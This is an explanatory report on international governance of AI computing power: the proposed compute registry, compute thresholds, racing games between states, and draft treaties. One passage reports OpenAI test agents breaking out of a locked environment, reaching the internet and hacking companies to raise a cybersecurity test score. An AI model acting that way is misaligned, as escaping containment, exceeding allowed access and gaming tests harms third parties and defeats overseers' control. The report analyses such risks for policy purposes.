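# International governance of AI computing power: the case for a multilateral body and the obstacles to it

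## What compute governance is and what the 2024 proposal asked for

Compute governance is the use of rules on chips, data centres and training runs to influence which AI systems people develop, and who develops them. "Compute" is short for computing power, which comes from specialised AI chips, mostly in large data centres. Developers need it to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it learns from data, and to run the finished model for users. The usual unit for measuring training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. European Union law singles out models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

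Governments already act on compute by subsidising chip factories, building public supercomputers and restricting exports of AI chips, as the United States has done towards China since October 2022. A single state, or the EU as a bloc, decides each of these measures. In May 2024 four researchers proposed an international body, the International Compute Governance Consortium (ICGC), which would record who owns large computing clusters (sets of chips that work together as one system) and write standards for their use.

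### Why compute is governable

The argument behind the proposal comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They compare data, algorithms and compute, the three technical inputs to an AI system. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and a government is unlikely to be able to withdraw it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one customer can use at a time. Sastry and colleagues use this difference to derive four properties that make compute a practical target for rules.

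Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, AI chips made by the US company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. The building that houses it can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the builder needs permits and a large grid connection. However, an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image does not show what the chips inside are computing. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware and no AI supercomputer.

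Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network. Most AI developers rent chips in a cloud provider's data centre, and the provider can cut off their access. Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips, and each type has known specifications for speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Research talent, which also matters a great deal to AI progress, has no comparable unit of measurement.

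The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for the design of data-centre AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones. TSMC depended on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market. Rules that bind a few firms in a few countries can therefore reach most of the world's AI chips, at least while the market stays this concentrated.

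The case for governing compute depends on a link between compute and what a model can do, and the two have increased together for more than a decade. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Researchers have also found that a model's performance on its training objective improves along regular curves, called "scaling laws", as compute, data and model size grow.

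The link has since weakened. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that developers now improve capability in ways that a count of training operations measures poorly, such as letting a model reason for longer when answering a user or training it on text generated by other models. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best indicator a regulator can have before a model's release. They advise using it to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of danger over time. Sastry and colleagues had already noted that a small specialised model, for example one for military use, can be dangerous with very little compute.

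### How long a training run takes

A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can work out roughly how quickly its owner could train a model of a given size. Erben and colleagues calculate the compute of a run as the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the duration, times the utilisation. Turned round to give the duration, the formula reads:

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

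Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for another calculation to finish.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that was the industry standard when Erben and colleagues wrote. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 25,000 H100s performs 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as long, nearly four months.

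The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The 12-day estimate rises to 23 days at 20% utilisation and falls below 8 days at 60%. Using an 8-bit number format roughly doubles the chip's peak speed. Still, the formula gives plausible results for real training runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 67 days for that run, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a leading training run.

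A second way to count training compute uses the size of the model and its training data instead of the hardware. A model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and its training data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed count for the same model gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

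The owner of a cluster has the figures for the hardware count, and the developer has those for the model count. If the two totals for one run differ widely, someone has made a mistake or left something out. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both counts.

### The International Compute Governance Consortium

Eva Behrens, David Janků, Bengüsu Özcan and Max Reddel proposed an institution based on these properties of compute in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a commentary dated 22 May 2024. According to their organisation, the Centre for Future Generations, they wrote it at the invitation of the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a think tank in Rome, for Italy's presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In October 2023, as part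 of the Hiroshima Process, the G7 had published guiding principles that called on developers of advanced AI to take measures against risk throughout an AI system's life.

In practice, the four researchers argued, governments were focusing mainly on models that already existed. Bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute test these models, but nobody understands their inner workings well enough to generalise from the tests. Rules on compute would apply before and during training. Sastry and colleagues also argue for acting early, because a finished model can run on a small number of chips and a thief or a careless owner can spread copies of it. A regulator who waits for deployment may therefore never find all of them.

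The G7 countries would help to found the ICGC, but any country could join, and the members would govern it together. Behrens and colleagues wanted it open because they regard the most extreme risks of AI as global and see no chance of cohesive action without states such as China. They conceded that national priorities differ, citing France's plans for heavy investment in AI. To bring in countries outside the G7, they suggested working through the G20, which includes China and India, and the series of AI safety summits that the UK began in 2023.

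The consortium would develop standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute. To write good standards, it would need to know who has compute and what they do with it, so it would start by collecting information, using two instruments.

One is a Global Compute Registry. Anyone with a large cluster located or operating in a member state would have to report its location, capacity and any change of ownership. Owners would also have to report who used the cluster, at home or abroad, and for what, including whether the user was training a specific or a general AI model and which uses and risks were foreseeable. They would have to verify each user's identity, a requirement Behrens and colleagues took from the "Know Your Customer" rules under which banks check who their clients are. Because so much AI development runs on rented chips, a list of owners alone would miss many developers.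 Once a year the registry would publish the world's total available compute and a projection of its growth.

The other instrument is a Compute Resource Impact Assessment, a standard procedure for judging how compute use affects the economy, society and the environment. It would set compute thresholds above which training a model counts as high-risk, and adjust them regularly. It would also examine how compute is distributed between sectors, populations and regions, on the reasoning that places with little of it fall behind in research, education and employment. Finally, it would cover the carbon footprint of computing clusters and chip manufacturing.

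So the assessment would address both dangerous concentrations of compute and unfair shortages of it. A government that cares only about the shortages would have some reason to join. The commentary does not discuss what the consortium should do when the two concerns conflict, as they would if a region short of compute wanted to build a cluster large enough for high-risk training.

Behrens and colleagues also suggested, in one sentence, that an organisation beyond the consortium might later manage access to compute, so that malicious actors and those with unsafe practices could not get enough of it to do serious damage. This is far more ambitious than the ICGC, which would not refuse compute to anyone.

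Sastry and colleagues describe a different kind of registry, which would track individual chips. Manufacturers and sellers would report each transfer of an AI chip, perhaps with a unique identifier built into the chip, and auditors could trace missing chips. The ICGC's registry would list clusters reported by their owners. This is simpler to set up because it needs no hardware changes or cooperation from chip makers, but it would miss any cluster whose owner didn't report it.

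Any such record would also create a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with detailed information on everyone's large training runs would attract commercial and state espionage, and that staff who move between the regulator and a company, or between countries, can take secrets with them. An international registry would hold that kind of information on rival states in one place.

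### One cluster's reporting duties

Suppose a Canadian company opens a data centre with the 25,000 H100s of the earlier example, and Canada is a member of the ICGC. The company would have to report the cluster's location and its capacity, 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second at peak speed, if the cluster counts as "large-scale". Behrens and colleagues did not put a number on that term or say whether the company would report to the Canadian government or directly to the consortium.

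Next, a foreign AI developer rents the whole cluster for two weeks. The Canadian company verifies the developer's identity and reports who received access and for what type of use. If the developer intends to train a general-purpose model, the company also reports that, along with the uses and risks that the parties foresee.

The developer's run lasts 12 days and reaches 10^25 FLOP. If the consortium had adopted the EU's figure as its threshold, a slightly longer run would count as high-risk. The developer's obligations would then depend on standards that the consortium would still have to write. The registry could not stop the run, and nobody from the consortium would visit the site.

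A year later the company sells 5,000 of the chips to a buyer in a country outside the consortium. It has to report the transfer, because Behrens and colleagues single out sales to non-members as especially important to record. The registry would show that 5,000 chips had left and where they went first, but not what happened to them afterward, unless the buyer also does business in a member state.

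### Four things a body can ask of states

Proposals for international compute governance differ widely in what they demand, and much of the disagreement about them comes from confusing four separate demands.

An international body can ask states to make the owners of clusters, or the developers of models, report facts such as location, capacity and the identity of users. This requires some administration by the state and some loss of secrecy. An international body usually has no power over private companies, so in practice each member would have to pass its own law to make reporting mandatory.

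It can call for common standards, with members agreeing on how to measure compute, the threshold at which training counts as high-risk, and what a careful developer does above that threshold. This is a greater concession for a state, which gives up some freedom to write its own rules but still applies the common rules itself and judges its own companies.

Inspection goes further than reporting because outsiders check whether the reports are true. They can do this by visiting data centres, examining records or reading logs that the chips produce. A state that accepts inspection lets foreigners look at facilities that may serve its armed forces or hold its companies' most valuable secrets.

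Finally, a body can ask for a compute cap, a binding upper limit on the compute that anyone may use for training. A state that accepts a cap gives up capability it could otherwise have had. Sastry and colleagues list technical means that could support a cap, such as physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, or a control that requires several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. They present these as ideas for research, and the nineteen of them disagree on which would be desirable.

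The ICGC asks for reporting and common standards, but has no inspectors and sets no caps. The later organisation that would manage access comes closer to a cap, though it would keep compute from dangerous users rather than limit everyone. The ICGC's modest scope makes the proposal easier for a government to accept. Common objections to compute caps do not apply directly to the ICGC, but it is open to the objection that, without inspectors, it has to trust what its members report.

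### What became of the precedents

Behrens and colleagues could say in May 2024 that they were building on existing law. They cited President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, and the EU's AI Act, which member states had given final approval the day before the commentary's date.

The American order was the closer model. It required owners to declare the existence, location and computing power of any cluster that was housed in a single data centre, linked by a fast network and capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At the 16-bit speed used above, that threshold corresponds to 100,000 H100s, so the imaginary Canadian cluster would have been at a quarter of the threshold in the United States. According to Erben and colleagues, the first real installation of 100,000 H100s was in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI reached that number in July 2024.

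The order also required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of their safety tests. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the 10^26 threshold, but one appeared to have passed the biological threshold. Another rule in the order, on foreign customers of cloud providers, resembles the ICGC's identity checks.

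In January 2025, on his first day in office, President Trump rescinded the order, which was the only precedent Behrens and colleagues had cited for a registry of clusters. Presidents can issue and rescind executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

The EU threshold remains in force. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

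The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for AI in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring to December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the obligations for general-purpose models kept their timetable. The 10^25 FLOP threshold was still in place in late 2026.

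Enforcement has only just begun. In late August 2026 the Commission requested information on safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. In the same month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

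Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would use up the time of a small staff. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year. In 2025 guidelines, the Commission set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

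The Commission may also receive notice only after training has begun. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know this one to three weeks before the main training begins. A provider that learned one week ahead could lawfully send its notice a week into training, when a 12-day run would be more than half over.

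The more important limitation for the ICGC is that the European threshold applies to models, so the developer has a duty to notify but the cluster's owner does not. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep a database of large clusters and require cloud providers to check their customers, which would be nearly a European version of the Global Compute Registry. But they find it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the legal authority to require such checks or to access cloud providers' data.

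## The case for a body open to every country

Behrens and colleagues want the ICGC open to every country because the extreme risks of AI are global. The full argument from that premise to China's membership has several steps:

1. The most extreme harms from AI would cross borders.
2. Governments can reduce those harms by governing compute.
3. If only some states restrain their developers, the danger remains in the others.
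4. So every state with a large amount of compute has to take part.
5. China is one of those states.

### From a global harm to a global body

The harms that concern Behrens and colleagues range from autonomous weapons and disinformation campaigns to an AI system that escapes human control and causes human extinction. A minor escape happened in 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a locked environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies in an attempt to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. An agent with internet access can reach servers abroad as easily as domestic ones.

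However, a global harm does not by itself justify a global body. Suppose one country held every chip suitable for training frontier AI. A system trained there could still endanger everyone, but that country's government could remove the danger with a domestic law, without a treaty. The case for including China therefore depends on the claim that the danger would remain if only some states restrained AI development. Behrens and colleagues neither state nor defend this claim.

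Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with estimates of how soon other developers would catch up if only some countries paused. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are based on the distance to the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how long the rest of the way to superintelligence would take.

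Pausing alone could even do harm. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells frontier AI and would lose business by pausing alone, but the argument doesn't depend on its source.

The claim may still be wrong for the United States. *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, starts from a complaint by leaders of American AI companies that Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. If they do, slowing American models would also slow Chinese ones, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation. The evidence is mostly social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate, and Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use.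 The essay adds that American companies could slow their public releases but keep their lead by continuing to work internally. That would do little about accidents inside the laboratories, such as the escape from OpenAI's test environment.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, describes two ways one state's rules can change what happens abroad, as an alternative to founding an institution. A state can use export controls to keep chips from other countries, although smugglers have got around some of the American ones. Or a large market can adopt strict rules that then spread to other jurisdictions, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect" when the market is the EU.

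Even if restraint by only some states leaves the danger elsewhere, that argument supports a smaller membership than the ICGC's, because it requires only states with a lot of compute to take part, and most countries have little. One reason to include the others is that owners can sell or move chips, which is why Behrens and colleagues want the registry to record transfers to non-members. Another is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and a country with little compute now could train it.

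It is difficult to get every country to join even a popular treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after signing. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so they would find a record like the NPT's inadequate.

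Taiwan is a special problem because most governments do not recognise it as a state, yet its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

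China's importance is the least disputed part of the argument. Whether it would join is much less certain, partly because a separate intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has been based in Shanghai since July 2026.

### Why a state may not restrain itself alone

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. Harms cross borders, checking compliance takes cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and states that compete with each other may neglect safety. A simple model from game theory shows when competition leads states to neglect safety and when it need not.

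Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race, without knowing what the other will do. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3, where a higher number is better for that state. If both race, each gets 1. A state that restrains while the other races gets 0. The result depends on the payoff for a state that races while the other restrains.

| What the state does | Payoff if the other restrains | Payoff if the other races |
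|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Races, if racing alone wins a lasting advantage | 4 | 1 |
| Races, if racing alone brings a catastrophe that the racer also suffers | 2 | 1 |

If racing while the other state holds back is worth 4, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states can work this out, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

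If racing alone is worth only 2, because the racer too bears the catastrophe, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let p be the probability, in one government's estimate, that the other state will restrain its developers. The average payoffs are:

restraining: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

racing: 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

The two are equal at p = 1/2. Restraint pays once a government thinks the other at least 50% likely to restrain.

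The 50% figure assumes a payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff is T, and T is no more than 3, restraint is at least as good as racing when p, the government's confidence that its rival will also show restraint, is 1 ÷ (4 − T) or higher. The government needs to be 67% confident if T is 2.5, but only 33% confident if T is 1 because it expects a worse catastrophe. Governments that fear AI more can therefore cooperate with less trust.

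It is hard to tell whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. His remarks could fit either game, because his reason for not pausing was a prediction about China, and even in an assurance game a government would race if it thought the other side was very unlikely to pause.

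The case for the assurance game is that some dangers are the same for the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) gives the examples of mass unemployment, terrorists with AI and rogue AI agents, which would cause turmoil whichever country had built the systems. On this view, the two governments mainly lack political will. But the payoffs change only if a government believes that its own AI, and not only its rival's, could cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

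In one essay, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too, which is how a player in an assurance game behaves. It also calls the incentive to defect secretly "enormous", because a developer that continued while the others paused could take the lead. A blog post on Continuations argues that companies gain less from racing than they assume, since their customers will need years to make full use of what current models can do.

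In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its text, as reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. In terms of the game, they want to make assurance possible before anyone has to rely on it.

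### What a registry could do

A compute registry does not change what a state gains by racing, so it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In an assurance game, where each state prefers restraint if the other is also restrained, a registry could raise each state's confidence in the other's restraint, but only if a racing state would find it hard to file the same reports as a restrained one.

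Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will show restraint, which is slightly too low for the government's own restraint to be worthwhile. The rival then files a report that shows no high-risk training. A restrained rival would always file such a report. If a racing rival could also always do so without anyone finding out, the estimate stays at 40%. If someone would expose a false report half the time, an unchallenged report raises the estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%, which is high enough to make restraint worthwhile. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, the estimate would rise to 50%.

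The ICGC would have no inspectors, so exposure would have to come from satellites, spies, whistleblowers, or a foreign customer whose account of a training run contradicts the cluster owner's. A registry could also lower p. If honest reports showed a rival rapidly building larger clusters, a government inclined to hold back would have a reason to race.

A registry may be more useful when states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other races, and then races for good. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in the first round, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, restraint can last if the other state notices the breach quickly and the first round does not decide the whole race. But Behrens and colleagues set no deadline for reports on who is using a cluster. The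 Canadian cluster in the earlier example needed only 12 days for its run, so a report filed months later would come too late to prevent it.

### Designs that would bind states more tightly

A body that can impose penalties can change the payoffs directly. If sanctions reduce a lone racer's payoff by more than 1 point, racing alone is worth less than 3 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in November 2025 that would do this and would also check whether members comply.

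The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its training data and a compute estimate in advance, and use only techniques from an approved list. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

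These limits are low. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Canadian cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^24 in about 28 hours. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models of that size more capable. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its parties already had, which forced them to scrap dozens of large warships.

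Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under optimistic assumptions, they take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner who stayed below the limit could not practically train a banned model.

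Members would also update their register of chips at least every 90 days and ask permission before moving any. Requests to sell chips to non-members would be denied by default. When the Canadian company sold 5,000 chips to a buyer outside the ICGC, it only had to report the sale. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would normally have to keep them, which would give the buyer's country a reason to join.

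The draft also bans some AI research. Without that ban, the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms would make ever smaller clusters dangerous, and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the head could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Members would first use export controls and sanctions against states outside the agreement, and could then disrupt dangerous projects by other means. AI Frontiers warns, however, that sabotage and retaliation over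 AI could spiral into a broader conflict.

Any country could join the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, but two countries would run it. Behrens and colleagues instead want all members to govern the ICGC together. When Scher and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in March 2025. Developers working above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes like the UK's would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

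This would let developers keep training large models, but it would work only if auditors could recognise a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues report the UK institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Small changes to a test's wording can significantly change the result. A ban based on size avoids this difficulty, but it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones.

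Supporters of such agreements disagree widely about how much compute should trigger the rules. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold varies by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 FLOP in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10^25 FLOP in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

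### Treaties are slower than AI

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing such rules and gave experts two years to write a text, but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The talks began about nine years before ChatGPT launched. An AI treaty that took as long as these talks would regulate technology that did not exist when negotiations began.

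The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991. Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust for earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and says "We don't have that long." Legislators of the New York State Assembly (2026) expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they called on the leading AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could verify. They did not see it as a replacement for government action.

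Supporters of a treaty can reply that reluctant states cause much of the delay. In the weapons talks, the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention that hosts these talks has 128 parties and has already produced a ban on blinding laser weapons. According to AI Frontiers, political will for a slowdown could appear quickly after a shock. Human inspectors inside AI companies could then check compliance without new technology. This reasonably explains why treaties stall, but it doesn't help a government that wants protection before the shock.

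Some designs try to build in speed. In a framework convention, such as the UN's 1994 convention on climate change, states first agree on general obligations and settle the details in later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report that Maas and Villalobos recommend this form for AI, with a list of planned protocols and a timetable for negotiating them. The emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft, which lets an official change a threshold for 30 days, serves the same purpose. But these devices mostly help an agreement keep up once states have concluded it, and the emergency power is no use during the years of negotiation before that.

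A staged start answers the objection better. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political will grows. A registry like the ICGC's would suit that early stage, because states could report their clusters while still debating other issues. But Maas and Villalobos caution that states now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and that the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties.

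### Abuse of power and capture

A body strong enough to stop dangerous training would have powers that someone could misuse. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, officials could read the code and data of every medium-sized training run and track where AI researchers work. The Executive Council could limit global AI chip production.

Scher and colleagues accept that this could enable authoritarian abuse, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that shared control between states, narrowly defined powers and transparency would limit the abuse. How convincing this is depends on how likely the reader thinks superintelligence is. Readers who expect it soon will accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent it, but for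 those who doubt it is coming, the proposal gives states new powers now to guard against a danger that may never arrive.

The Council's two founding members could also use the agreement for their own ends. The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other but don't protect anyone else. Transfers of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both, so together they could keep other countries out of the industry. A surprise inspection of a suspected site requires consensus in the Council, so either could block an inspection of itself, although both would still have their own intelligence services and the routine monitoring of declared sites. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could act quickly, and they expect that it may expand. Each new member with a veto would make it harder for the founders to use the body for their own ends, but would also slow it down.

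Companies may try to capture such a body too. According to Axios, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores said on social media that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits.

The ICGC would have much less power to abuse, because it could not stop a training run or withhold chips. Its members would still need a voting rule for standards and thresholds, and Behrens and colleagues do not propose one. If each country had one vote and a simple majority decided, states with hardly any compute could outvote the few that own most of it. A consensus rule would let any single member block a standard that all the others wanted.

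## The case for national control

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so supporters of national control argue that the country can already do through its own laws much of what an international body would have to negotiate. Courts can enforce national laws with penalties, and a government can pass them without getting a rival's consent or revealing where its strategic assets are and what they are for.

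People who argue this way want different things from national law. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the United States to use export controls to maximise its lead in compute over China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to slow frontier AI development. He rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). President Trump rejects international regulation and has resisted most new domestic regulation.

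### Shares of world compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including the other six members of the G7, share the remaining 18% or so. The largest Chinese sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

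Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies' share was just over 5% and falling, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI's median estimate suggests, the Chinese share is closer to 7.5%.

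Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these figures count a rented chip as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so a law that bound only a few cloud companies would still reach most of their training runs. The figures also don't show where the chips are. American cloud companies often build abroad, and American law can reach a chip either because it is in the United States or because an American company owns it. Its total reach is therefore greater than 72%. The figures are all estimates, and Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "other" owners.

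### Chokepoints in the supply chain

American influence also extends to chips that nobody has built yet. An advanced AI chip needs three components that few companies can supply, which Epoch AI tracks by quarter:

- Logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processor's circuits. For leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan.
- Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC also does this, with a process called CoWoS.
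- High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. South Korean companies make most of it.

ASML's lithography machines are further up the supply chain. The United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and IFP attributes the bottlenecks in Chinese chip production to these controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. IFP recommends also banning all exports of deep ultraviolet immersion machines to China. These are older lithography tools that Chinese chipmakers can still use to make fairly advanced chips.

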